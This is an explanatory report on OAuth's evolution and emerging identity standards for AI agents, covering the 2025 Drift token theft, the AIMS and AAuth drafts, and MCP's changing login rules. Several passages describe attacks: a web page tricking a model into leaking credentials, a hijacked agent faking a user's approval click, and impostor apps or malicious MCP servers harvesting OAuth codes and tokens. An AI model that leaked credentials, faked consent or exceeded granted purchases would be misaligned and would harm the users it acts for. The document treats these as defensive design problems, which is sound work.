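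OAuth 2.1 is meant to merge the standard with these repairs. It requires PKCE and leaves out the implicit grant and the password option. It first appeared as an individual proposal in early 2020, and progress has been slow. Slides from an IETF meeting in March 2025 included a plan for a final review within the working group before the next meeting, that July. The newest draft, the seventeenth, dates from October 2026, and the group now aims to submit the document for IETF approval in December 2026.

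Publication will not disable old implementations. Google can stop Chrome from accepting a certificate authority, but nobody has similar power over OAuth, because each service runs its own authorization server and decides which options to keep.

### Three attempts to bring back proof of possession

Engineers at Google and Microsoft tried again to tie tokens to keys with Token Binding, which put the check into the encrypted connection. The browser made a separate key pair for each site and used it to sign a value derived from the connection. The site could then issue cookies and tokens that worked only with that key. This required changes to browsers, encryption libraries and the equipment that handles encrypted traffic for large sites. The IETF published the core specifications in October 2018, but Google removed support from Chrome the same year, and the version for OAuth never got past a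 draft.

The second attempt, finished in 2020, ties a token to the certificate an app presents when it connects. The app can sign that certificate itself, so Chrome's new rule on client certificates does not prevent this. The method suits company servers much better than phones or browsers, where managing certificates is awkward.

DPoP, published in September 2023, needs no change to the encrypted connection. The app generates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token, and the authorization server ties the token to that key. With each later request, the app sends the token and a small signed statement containing the request's address and method, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The resource server checks that the signature matches the key. The signed statement does not cover the body of the request, so the server cannot use it to detect changes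 to the contents.

Goland had sketched something close to this in *What's the use case for signing OAuth 2.0 requests?* (October 2010), a statement signed with the app's key that names the server it is for and contains the original token. The idea took thirteen years to become a standard. In *Fixing OAuth 2.0 with OpenID Connect* (2016), a developer of IdentityServer, software for running authorization servers, complained that proof of possession seemed to have very low priority, even though his team had already got it working. In July 2026 the agenda of the IETF's OAuth group included a presentation on using signed web requests for proof of possession, an approach even closer to that of OAuth 1.0.

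The available signs suggest that only a minority of services require proof of possession today, though there seems to be no public count. Engvall (2025) points out that FAPI 2.0, a stricter set of rules for banking and other sensitive uses, requires either DPoP or certificate-bound tokens. The social network Bluesky requires DPoP from apps that connect to it. But OAuth 2.1 (Hardt and colleagues) only recommends proof of possession, so a service can accept plain bearer tokens and still comply.

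### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let those companies connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, and in August 2025 an intruder used stolen copies of them.

The intruder exported large volumes of data from Salesforce customers' accounts from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, according to an advisory from the Google Threat Intelligence Group. The group knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

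The tokens gave the intruder the same access to Salesforce data as the Drift integration had. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that the intruder did not need a password or a way around multi-factor authentication. Short expiry times offered little protection, because the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens. The records the intruder exported contained passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, any of which could give access to other systems.

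Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* adds that the intruder had also used stolen tokens on 9 August to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email feature. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials of every app connected to Drift.

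OAuth made this theft easier to stop than shared passwords would have. Two companies could cut off Drift's access to the records of hundreds of customers without locking out any employees. But each service could revoke only the tokens it had issued, and revoking them didn't disable the passwords and cloud keys the intruder had already copied. The revocation also came at least twelve days after the data theft began. Rapid7 notes that this kind of misuse is hard to detect because Salesforce trusts the tokens. An investigator could use the logs to trace the activity to Drift's connection, but a bearer token can't show whether Drift or a thief sent a particular request.

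Proof of possession might have helped, depending on where Drift kept its keys. Investigators later traced the theft to Drift's own cloud systems, where an intruder might have found the private keys next to the tokens. If Drift had kept the keys in secure hardware, the intruder could perhaps have requested signatures while inside those systems, as at DigiNotar, but could not have kept using the tokens from elsewhere.

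### Why a few companies handle so many logins

OAuth gives an app access to an account without identifying the owner. Websites used it for login anyway. They requested a token, used it to get the user's identifier from the provider, and treated that identifier as proof of who was visiting. OpenID Connect, a 2014 standard built on OAuth 2.0, made this safer. Consumer websites usually offer only a few login buttons, with Google, Facebook and Apple the most familiar.

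The protocol encouraged this to some extent. OAuth 2.0 did not define how an app finds an authorization server or registers with it. Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* quotes the standard's warning that without these parts, developers have to configure an app by hand for each server. A website's developers therefore had to sign up with each provider before visitors could use it, and it made sense to start with the providers that had the most users. Bearer tokens were another reason to keep to a few well-known providers. Hammer argued in 2010 that the tokens were "simply too dangerous" once apps had to deal with servers their developers had not chosen in advance.

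Goland disputed this too. In *Bearer Tokens, Discovery and OAuth 2.0* (2010), he argued that extensions could let apps find new servers safely even with bearer tokens, though he admitted that Hammer's criticism had helped him find a flaw in his proposal. The IETF later published optional extensions for automatic registration (2015) and for looking up a server's details (2018). They did little to increase the number of login options that apps offer. The large providers still expect developers to register with them and accept their terms.

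The history before 2012 also points to market power. An earlier login standard, OpenID, let people use any provider they liked, even their own website, and had the signatures Hammer wanted, but it still lost out to the big companies' login buttons. Facebook launched its login service for other websites in 2008, well before OAuth 2.0 existed. In 2019, Apple announced that apps offering other companies' logins would generally have to offer Apple's as well, a requirement it could impose because it controlled the App Store, not because of any login protocol.

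Market power therefore looks like the larger cause. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the protocol's critics, because the missing parts arrived after websites had built their logins around a few providers. Those parts might have made more difference in 2012.

A more ambitious attempt, OpenID Federation 1.0, was finished only in February 2026, after nine and a half years of work. It lets organisations in a federation trust each other without a separate arrangement between every pair. Among the early deployments, Musings on Digital Identity, a blog on identity standards, singles out Italy, where the state sets the rules for the national login system. In OAuth 2.1, registration and discovery are still optional extensions. Leaving them optional matters more for AI agents than it did for websites, because an agent may need to use a service its developers have never heard of.

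## The IETF draft that treats agents as ordinary software workloads

An OAuth app traditionally gets a separate identifier from each service it registers with, which works poorly for agents that keep connecting to new services. One proposed remedy is to give an agent the kind of identity that companies already give their own running programs, which engineers call workloads. In a large company, thousands of workloads call one another, and an automatic system issues and renews a credential for each. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for this, and an IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing related standards.

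*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies this approach to AI agents in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The first version, published in March 2026, had authors from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Engineers from OpenAI and Okta joined later. The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September the IETF's page for it listed a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, as the replacement for the 6 July version. Adoption gives the group control of the text but is not IETF approval, so any detail of the July version can still change.

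AIMS describes how to combine existing protocols and adds no new ones. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by someone involved in the draft, argues that the field lacks a way to assemble its standards, rather than the standards themselves. This slightly overstates how finished the standards are. Eleven of the documents that the July version of AIMS lists as essential references were unfinished IETF drafts, including the one that defines the credentials.

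### From identifier to audit log

Suppose Ana's employer runs her travel agent on its own servers. Under AIMS, each agent first gets exactly one identifier. Ana's agent might have spiffe://employer.example/agent/travel-4821, where employer.example names the trust domain (the systems for which one organisation issues identities) and /agent/travel-4821 names the agent.

The next layer is a credential, either a certificate or a signed token, that ties the identifier to a key pair. It must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys for this purpose because the keys don't show who is using them and are hard to replace.

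Provisioning is how the agent gets its credential. When the agent starts, a component of the company's system checks facts about it, such as where it is running and which software the company deployed there. The component issues a credential only if these facts match the company's rules, and it can check them again at each renewal. The checks can include evidence from secure hardware, but AIMS does not require it.

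The agent can then authenticate itself in two ways. It can present a certificate as it opens an encrypted connection, which works well unless a proxy or load balancer ends that connection and starts another. Or it can sign each request, so the proof of identity passes through the proxy intact. Somebody could capture and resend a signed request, so the recipient also has to check who the request was for, how old it is and whether it has arrived before.

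AIMS uses OAuth for authorization. It requires tamper-evident logs for monitoring, and these must record at least the agent, the user if there is one, what the agent asked to do, the decision and any later revocation. Each organisation sets its own policy on who may do what.

### What the token contains

Ana approves her agent's access through the usual OAuth flow. The agent proves its identity to the authorization server with its workload credential instead of a stored secret. It might then receive this access token for the employer's travel service:

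```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://employer.example/agent/travel-4821",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://travel.employer.example",
  "scope": "trips:book",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "jti": "b81c6f02"
}
```

The "client_id" field names the agent and "sub" names the user, so the token represents delegation rather than impersonation. The service must consider both identities when it decides whether to allow a request. The other fields give the issuer, the intended recipient, the scope of the permission, the start and end of the token's five-minute lifetime, and a token ID. The token doesn't include Ana's $1,200 limit, because its scope covers booking trips in general. The authorization server would have to add the limit in another field, or the travel service would have to look it up.

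The travel service may consist of several smaller programs, such as one that checks company policy and one that pays. If they pass Ana's access token among themselves, a copy may leak and let a thief start a different booking. AIMS therefore has the service exchange the access token for a transaction token. The issuer adds details of this booking, such as the $640 price and a unique transaction number. The internal programs accept the new token only for that booking at that price, and nobody can use it as an access token.

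A transaction token is for use inside one organisation. To hire the ticket seller's sub-agent, Ana's agent needs a token from the seller:

1. The agent sends its current token to the employer's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the ticket seller.
2. The employer's server returns a short-lived signed statement of whom the agent acts for and what it may do, leaving out internal details the seller doesn't need.
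3. The agent presents this statement to the ticket seller's authorization server, which checks the signature and decides whether to accept the employer's word.
4. The seller's server issues its own access token, and the agent uses it to call the sub-agent.

The sub-agent can repeat the procedure to get a token from the airline. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) reported in August that the IETF's steering group had approved the underlying specification, so this part of AIMS is nearly a finished standard.

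The procedure does not help the seller decide whether to trust the employer. Two companies with a contract can agree on that in advance. An airline that receives requests from thousands of employers and ticket sellers would need a list of the authorization servers it trusts, and it would rely on the ticket seller's account of what Ana's employer said about her. According to the IETF's notes of a WIMSE meeting in July, two members proposed a standard way for one trust domain to find another's keys. That would save some configuration, but it would not show that a company is honest, because a fraudulent company can easily publish keys too.

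### Keeping credentials away from the model

The July version added a rule that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The model can produce an instruction such as "buy this seat", and the ordinary software around it attaches the credential and sends the request. If the model could read the credential, a malicious web page might cause it to copy the credential into a message or form.

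The rule prevents credential theft, but not misuse like that in the 2025 GitHub incident. A model that cannot read its credentials can still generate the wrong request, and the surrounding software will sign it as usual.

Many agents ask for approval with a box such as "Allow this purchase?" Under AIMS, a click in that box does not count as authorization. The agent must also get a grant from the authorization server, for example by having the server send a notification to Ana's phone. The airline cannot see what happened on Ana's screen, and a faulty or hijacked agent could report a click that she never made.

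Kasselman and colleagues suggest a protocol called CIBA for such notifications, but admit that it fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task. In CIBA the agent starts the request for approval, but the airline may be the one to discover that approval is needed. DeCock describes an early draft that addresses this. Suppose the fare rises to $980 while the agent is booking. The airline refuses the request and returns a signed description of the purchase, which the agent must pass on unchanged, so it cannot make the fare look lower than it is. Ana's authorization server shows her the description, and if she agrees, it issues a token for that purchase only.

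This is an improvement on a box that the agent controls, though Ana can still approve without reading. Some members of the WIMSE group doubt that identity standards should cover such late approvals. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the notes of a 3 June meeting, records a debate over whether applications should handle them instead.

### Can short lifetimes replace revocation?

Kasselman and colleagues write that short-lived credentials offer an alternative to explicit revocation. This is a good argument about theft, because a thief who cannot renew a copied credential soon loses access, even if nobody notices the theft. The web's move to shorter-lived certificates also supports the argument.

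The argument is weaker for an agent that misbehaves. Such an agent still runs on the right machine with the right software, so the system keeps renewing its credential. To end its access, somebody must tell the issuer to stop, which is itself a form of revocation, and then wait for the last credential to expire. An agent that buys a seat every five seconds needs three minutes and twenty seconds to buy forty, so it could finish before even a five-minute credential expires.

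Lifetimes can also add up. If the agent gets a one-hour access token seconds before its credential expires, it can keep buying seats for that hour. When the token comes from another organisation, Ana's employer does not control how long it lasts.

AIMS also provides a way to cut off access before a token expires. Through its monitoring layer, services can subscribe to notices that someone has withdrawn access, and a service that receives such a notice must stop accepting the old tokens. Subscribing is optional, so an airline that has not subscribed could keep accepting a token until it expires.

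### Chains of agents and copies of agents

The sample token can identify only one user and one agent. When the sub-agent contacts the airline, "client_id" can identify the sub-agent and "sub" can identify Ana, but neither field can also identify Ana's own agent, which chose the seller and passed on her limit. AIMS recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain from their logs. When the chain spans several companies, someone must obtain and match the logs of the employer, the ticket seller and the airline.

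Participants in the June meetings raised this repeatedly. George Fletcher, who works on delegation in the OAuth group, said agents need more than fields for a user and a single actor. At the WIMSE meeting, another participant asked the authors to make sure they cover chains of several agents.

Karthik Rampalli presented PEDIGREE, a proposal for a related problem, at the July meeting. When a main agent starts helpers, they often use its credentials, so every request appears to an outside service to come from the main agent. Two AIMS authors were not sure this needed a new mechanism. One asked how the helpers could share a credential that requires proof of possession, and the other said OAuth already had ways to prevent sharing. But if the helpers run on the same machine, they may be able to use the same key.

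AIMS also doesn't specify whether the agent's one identifier names the software or a running copy of it, the same ambiguity as in OAuth. If each copy has its own identifier, the airline can block one copy without blocking the rest, but the airline may not know that fifty others are running the same faulty release. A credential may contain extra details such as a version number, but AIMS defines no standard field for it. The identifier's meaning could become hard to change, because once services have built access rules and years of logs around "client_id", a new meaning for the field would break them.

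In June, Yaron Sheffer supported the work in the WIMSE group but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear where WIMSE ends and OAuth begins. In July, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it mixed up definitions, and another did not accept its basic premise that all agents are workloads. For example, an agent that has only a client identifier and a stored secret has no system behind it to check its software and renew its credential. Many agents on people's own laptops are probably closer to this than to an agent on an employer's server.

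### The Workload Authorization Grant

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) is a more specific proposal that adapts AIMS for platforms hosting many agents for each customer, and it shows what a service might have to build. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft of 3 August is exploratory and does not represent the company's position. Later that month, the draft had no working group backing it, and many of its sections were still placeholders.

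The draft addresses an ordinary office problem. An employee creates an agent for a project or a chat channel, but only an administrator can issue credentials for the services the agent will use. To avoid waiting for the administrator each time, companies give all their agents the same credential. The services then cannot tell which agent did what.

In Carleton's design, the administrator sets up each service once, by recording the address of an issuer that the platform runs for that customer alone. The service fetches the issuer's public keys from that address, so the two sides exchange no secrets. Employees can then create agents freely. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a statement about it, and the service's authorization server exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token. The server must recognise a new agent on first contact if the statement comes from the recorded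 issuer.

Carleton's sample statement is for a "Support Triage Agent" at a company called Acme. It contains the agent's permanent identifier, team name, role and chat channel. The statement expires after 300 seconds. The service decides what those properties allow. For instance, it might let any agent with the role "responder" read support tickets. Renaming the agent doesn't change its identifier, which the platform must never reassign to another agent.

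The service only has to change the part of its authorization server that issues tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already offer a similar arrangement, called workload identity federation. However, the chair of the WIMSE group noted in July that the three implementations differ.

This design gives the platform great power, because anyone who can use its signing key can invent an agent with any role. DigiNotar's intruder had that kind of power over every website. One stolen key would do less damage here, since each service accepts an issuer only for the customer it belongs to. But a break-in at the platform could expose many customers' keys at once.

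Other limits are more immediate. The signed statement is a bearer credential, and Carleton lists proof of possession as unfinished. The platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it, so an agent with a 300-second statement and an hour-long access token could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. The draft also covers only agents that act on their own behalf, such as a team's triage agent, so it would not let Ana's agent show that it is booking for Ana.

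### The June dispute over OAuth

By June 2026 the OAuth group had more proposals for agents than its members could read. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), from a meeting on 1 June, records that Fletcher used an AI model to find and sort them. He counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. He asked how many anyone had deployed and how many an AI had written.

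At that meeting, Dick Hardt, who edited the finished OAuth 2.0 standard, said that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. He has proposed a new protocol, AAuth. Pieter Kasselman, the lead author of AIMS, distinguished between practical additions that would help existing OAuth users soon and replacing infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Hardt said extending OAuth was useful for people who need only a little more from it, and Kasselman acknowledged that the existing infrastructure might eventually need a bigger overhaul. The practical dispute is about how a small group of volunteers should spend its time. The group was preparing a new charter, the document that defines its work, and one of its chairs said members could discuss AAuth within the group before deciding whether AAuth needed a separate one. Fletcher warned that a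 broader charter would achieve little if the same three people did all the work.

### How AAuth works

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives each running copy of an agent its own identifier and key. The identifier looks like an email address ending in the domain of the agent provider, which vouches for the agent. The agent signs every request, so it doesn't use bearer tokens, and it can call a service for the first time without registering.

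The other new party is the person server. Ana chooses one, and it speaks for her to other services, asks for her consent and keeps a record of what her agents do. A service such as the airline can choose among five ways of granting access:

| Access mode | What the airline learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent provider |
| Resource-managed | Which person the agent acts for | The airline's own login |
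| Person identity | Which person the agent acts for | The person server |
| Person-server authorization | The person and the access they agreed to | The person server |
| Federated authorization | The person and a decision under the airline's policy | The airline's access server |

Suppose Ana's agent goes straight to the airline, which uses the fourth mode:

1. The agent gets a person token from Ana's person server. It identifies her to this airline by a pseudonym that other companies don't see.
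2. The agent asks the airline for a seat. The airline replies with a resource token, its own signed description of the access required.
3. The agent takes this to the person server, which compares it with the task Ana approved, called a mission, and asks her if it is unsure.
4. The person server issues an auth token tied to the agent's key. The agent presents the token to the airline and signs the purchase.

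The mission is written in ordinary language because Hardt doubts that companies could agree on a machine-readable vocabulary for what is appropriate. The person server, or an AI model it uses, therefore has to judge, for example, whether a purchase makes sense for a conference in Lisbon.

If the ticket seller buys the seat instead, it signs with its own key and requests the tokens from Ana's person server. Hardt does not require permissions to shrink at each step. For example, a flight-booking service may need a payment company to charge a card, which neither Ana nor her agent could do directly. The person server evaluates each step separately, so Ana relies on its decisions, whereas a stricter system would enforce a fixed limit.

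In the last three modes, the airline sees neither the agent's identifier nor the chain behind the request. Hardt left them out on purpose, because an airline that knew which company's agent was calling could refuse a competitor's product, and Ana would look like a new customer each time she changed agents. The airline can still block the key that signed a request, but it needs the person server's help to identify the agent or trace the chain.

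AAuth lets issuers tell a service that they have revoked a token. If the message doesn't arrive, or the service can't receive it, an auth token keeps working for up to an hour. An agent token that the airline accepts directly cannot be revoked there and may last 24 hours. Hardt advises anyone who needs immediate termination to use shorter token lifetimes, and AIMS takes the same approach.

### Who uses it, and the case for each side

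In June Hardt said that AAuth had three deployments and four on the way, but the minutes do not name them. The draft of 25 September lists four implementations, all rated "exploratory". One is from Hardt's company, Hellō, and two are from the same outside developer. The protocol is also changing quickly. It had three types of token when Hardt first filed it on 2 April and five by September. It remains an individual proposal without a working group.

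The best argument for extending OAuth is that services already run it. An airline could adopt Carleton's design by changing one part of its authorization server, while the full version of AAuth needs person servers that hardly anyone operates yet. OAuth extensions also address some of Hardt's complaints, including DPoP and a newer draft that lets an app identify itself with a web address it controls instead of registering at each service.

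Hardt can reply that those answers are optional, and that optional security in OAuth often went unused, whereas AAuth requires signatures from the start. His stronger argument concerns people who have no employer to vouch for them. In AIMS, the exchange between organisations begins with an authorization server on Ana's side. If she were booking a holiday for herself, she might not have one, and without a person server in its place she would have to log in separately at each service her agent used.

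The airline would then have to decide whether to trust a person server it had never heard of. Anyone can run one, including a fraudster. Hardt says AAuth provides continuity, not identity proofing. The airline can tell that the same customer has come back, which may be enough to sell a prepaid ticket. But if the payment later bounces, the airline has only a pseudonym and the name of a server.

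## How the Model Context Protocol changed its login rules while in use

AIMS and AAuth have few users so far, so they are still easy to rewrite. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a better test of whether an agent standard can change once it is widely used. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. By July 2026 its main software libraries had nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so this is not a count of users.

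An MCP server offers tools. The airline might run a server with one tool for searching flights and another for booking seats. Ana's AI application contains an MCP client, which connects to the server and calls the tools the model chooses. Some servers run on the user's computer and others are remote. The airline's would be remote, and the airline would need to identify who is calling it.

The protocol's first version did not require login for remote servers. The project had tightened the rules four times by mid-November, according to Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026).

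| Version | Main changes to login | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth rules; apps should be able to register themselves automatically | Remote servers had no common login method |
| 18 June 2025 | A separate server can issue tokens; clients must name a token's recipient | Extra work for tool developers; malicious servers could collect tokens |
| 25 November 2025 | Apps should identify themselves by a web address | Registrations piled up, and nobody checked them |
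| 28 July 2026 | Clients check who issued a code; automatic registration is deprecated | Clients could confuse one token issuer with another |

### Separating the tools from the tokens

The March rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025) left authorization optional. Tool servers that used it could have a separate authorization server, but clients were supposed to look for the login pages at the tool server's own domain. So a developer who only wanted to offer a flight search also seemed to need a system for logging people in and issuing tokens.

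Eight days later, Parecki argued in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (2025) that little more had to change than how the client finds the authorization server. Parecki co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft and works at Okta, which sells login services. He proposed that the tool server publish a small file naming its authorization server. The client reads the file and completes the usual OAuth flow with that server. The airline can then keep its existing login system or buy one, and its tool server only has to check tokens.

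MCP adopted this in June, eleven weeks after Parecki's post, although work on the file format had begun in 2016.

### Naming a token's recipient

The June version also dealt with malicious tool servers. Suppose Ana connects her agent to a weather service that falsely names the airline's authorization server as its own. She logs in to the real airline and approves the request. The agent receives a working airline token and sends it to the weather service, which can then use it to book seats.

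To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June requires clients requesting a token to name the server it is for. The airline's authorization server can then refuse to issue a token for a weather service it doesn't know. Or it can write the recipient into the token, and the airline's tool server will reject a token meant for another server.

The July 2026 version addresses a related mistake, in which a client gets an authorization code from an honest server and sends it to a malicious one. The honest server can now include its name in the response, and the client must check that name before using the code. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, this attack is more common with MCP because one client deals with many servers. Authorization servers are so far only encouraged to send their names, so clients can't always make this check.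 The maintainers plan to make clients reject responses without a name in a future version.

### How an app registers itself

An app needs an identifier before it can ask for a token. Developers used to get one by registering with each service, but an MCP user can paste in the address of a server that the app's developer has never heard of. The March rules therefore recommended dynamic client registration, the optional OAuth extension from 2015. In a comment that Willison (2025) republished, Kenton Varda wrote that practically nobody had implemented the extension before MCP.

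If Ana's travel app used this method with the airline, it would work as follows:

1. The app sends the airline's authorization server its name and a return address. It doesn't have to log in to do so.
2. The server stores both and replies with a new client identifier.
3. The app sends Ana's browser to the server with that identifier. She logs in, sees the app's name and approves.
4. The server sends an authorization code to the return address, and the app exchanges it for a token.

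Nobody checks the name in step 1, so an impostor can register as "Claude Desktop", give a return address on their own website, and email Ana a link that starts at step 3. She logs in to the real airline and approves a name she trusts, and the impostor gets the code. PKCE does not prevent this, because the impostor started the login and so has the secret.

Parecki had pointed out in April that this kind of registration leaves no record linking an app to its developer, and he expected most commercial services to keep it off their main systems. It also causes problems with honest apps. An August 2025 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that each installation usually registers separately, so an administrator may find thousands of entries for one app. The server also has no safe way to tell an app that its identifier has expired. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD)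 for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes the same build-up of registrations on GitLab's server.

### Using a web address as the identifier

Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed the replacement in July 2025. The developer publishes a short file, and the file's web address becomes the app's identifier:

```json
{
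  "client_id": "https://travelapp.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Travel App",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
}
```

The login then changes:

1. The app sends Ana's browser to the airline's authorization server, with the file's address as its identifier and the return address it wants to use.
2. Ana logs in, and the server fetches the file.
3. The server checks that the "client_id" in the file matches the file's address, and that the file lists the return address. It can also check the domain against a list of developers the airline accepts.
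4. Ana sees the app's name and approves. The server sends the code to the return address.

An impostor can no longer use a real app's identifier with a return address on another website, because the real app's file doesn't list that address. The impostor can still publish a file with "Claude Desktop" as the name, but only at a different domain, which Ana might notice if the approval page displays it prominently.

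The new method is weaker for programs on a laptop, where the return address often points to the laptop itself, as in the example. A malicious program can use the real app's identifier and wait for the code at the same local address. The airline still fetches the genuine file, so Ana sees the real app's name. Carleton and Parecki concede that their proposal doesn't prevent this. Dynamic registration had the same weakness. To exploit it, an attacker has to get Ana to run a program, which is harder than getting her to click a link. The developer's own server could add protection by signing a short-lived statement for each login, though an attacker might be able to relay requests to that server.

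The change also affects what the airline can trace and block. Every copy of the app now has the same identifier, so the airline can block them all with one entry, and it can use the domain as a starting point for finding the developer. Under dynamic registration, the airline could in principle block a single installation by its identifier. To stop one installation now, it would have to block Ana's account or the token.

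The November 2025 rules recommended metadata documents and downgraded dynamic registration from recommended to permitted (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Metadata documents are based on an IETF draft that the OAuth group had just adopted, according to slides from an IETF meeting that month. The July 2026 rules still refer to the first working-group version of that draft, so later changes to it could force MCP to change again.

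### What servers actually run

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 53% of MCP servers use static keys and only 8.5% use OAuth, figures that have been widely repeated. The study comes from Astrix, a security company that sells tools for managing such credentials. Skverer's team searched GitHub, favouring popular projects, and downloaded the introductory README files of 5,205 repositories. A language model then classified the credentials each file mentioned, placing 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category.

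There were probably fewer servers than the "over 5,200" in the headline. Skverer found that about 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real MCP server, and estimated that the rest made up about 19% of the 20,000 on GitHub, or about 3,800.

More importantly, the study mostly measured the credentials a server uses to reach other services, such as a GitHub key. MCP's login rules cover how clients log in to the server, not those credentials. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many of the services behind MCP servers do not support OAuth, so users have to supply a long-lived key.

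*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured logins directly. The researchers used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 answered correctly. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any login, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static keys. The two studies measured different things, so OAuth use did not necessarily rise from 8.5% to 30%.

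Many of the open servers may be harmless. Most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The search engines miss servers behind company firewalls.

Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 46% advertised dynamic registration. The researchers tested 119 of these and found at least one security flaw in each. All but five accepted any return address from an anonymous sender, which is what the impostor in Ana's case needs. 81 let a client skip or weaken PKCE, which MCP had required of clients since March 2025.

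These rates probably overstate the problem for MCP as a whole, because the study tested only servers with dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. But the rates do show that publishing a rule did little to make these servers enforce it. The study dates from May 2026, so it can't show how many operators have adopted the July version.

### Who decides on changes

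GitHub announced that MCP has moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. A group of core maintainers sets the protocol's priorities. Changes to the specification start as written proposals, and working groups sort through the proposals in their area.

Changes to the login rules go through an earlier screening step in the Model Context Protocol Authorization Interest Group. Its June 2026 charter lets anyone join its fortnightly calls. Before the group can propose a working group to solve a problem, it needs a written description of the problem and rough consensus on a call. Community moderators and core maintainers then decide whether to approve the working group. Since the July release, a proposal for the core standard also needs a matching test in the project's test suite before it can become final.

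Starting with the problem may spare MCP the flood of drafts that Fletcher complained about in the OAuth group. But a few people still do much of the work. The interest group's three facilitators come from Okta, Amazon and Anthropic, and two of them, Parecki and Carleton, wrote the metadata proposal. Small server operators can also join the calls, but they are less likely to have staff to send.

The maintainers have also started making changes more slowly. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) describes a 14-day testing period for the November 2025 version. The maintainers allowed ten weeks for the July 2026 version. Under a new policy, they must wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it.

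### Who paid for the changes

Dynamic registration will stay in the standard until at least July 2027. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), an app that supports every method first looks for an identifier its developer obtained in advance, then tries a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and finally asks the user to type in the details. Developers have to maintain all four methods if they want their app to work everywhere.

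If the airline accepts both methods without restricting return addresses, an impostor can still use dynamic registration to carry out the old attack. Ana is safer only once the airline limits dynamic registration or turns it off, and turning it off locks out apps that haven't been updated.

The maintainers were willing to break parts of the protocol other than the login rules. The July version removed the sessions that had linked a client's successive requests, and developers who relied on them had to rewrite their code. The project's four main libraries supported the new version on release day, so many developers could get most of the change by updating a library. The maintainers were probably more reluctant to break the login rules because authorization servers often belong to companies with no part in MCP, and the maintainers can't update those servers.

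The changes also shifted work between the parties. The June 2025 change saved tool developers from building login systems, but client developers had to add the new lookup. Metadata documents save authorization servers from storing an ever-growing list of registrations, but app developers have to host a file, and authorization servers have to fetch files from addresses supplied by strangers. An attacker could supply the address of a private page inside the airline's network, so the server has to block requests to private addresses.

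Users have had to approve each connection separately. An optional extension can now remove most of these approvals for employees. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. With the extension, Ana's employer decides which MCP servers she may use, and she gets access to all of them by logging in once at work.

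MCP's standard login still assumes that a person approves access in a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap* that this works poorly for agents that run in the cloud while the user is away, or that pass narrower authority to sub-agents. Their August plan includes finishing MCP's rules for DPoP and defining a standard way for servers to recognise agents. Widespread adoption will be harder for DPoP than for a metadata file, because a copied token becomes useless only at servers that check DPoP signatures, and thousands of separate operators run MCP servers.

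## Web Bot Auth: signed web requests and who may demand them

An MCP server can refuse a client that has no token, but most web pages don't require visitors to identify themselves. An airline, for example, lets anyone search its fares without logging in, and the visitor may well be an agent. Web Bot Auth is a protocol in which an agent signs its requests to websites so a site can tell which service sent them. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, proposed it in May 2025.

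### Why a name and an address are weak evidence

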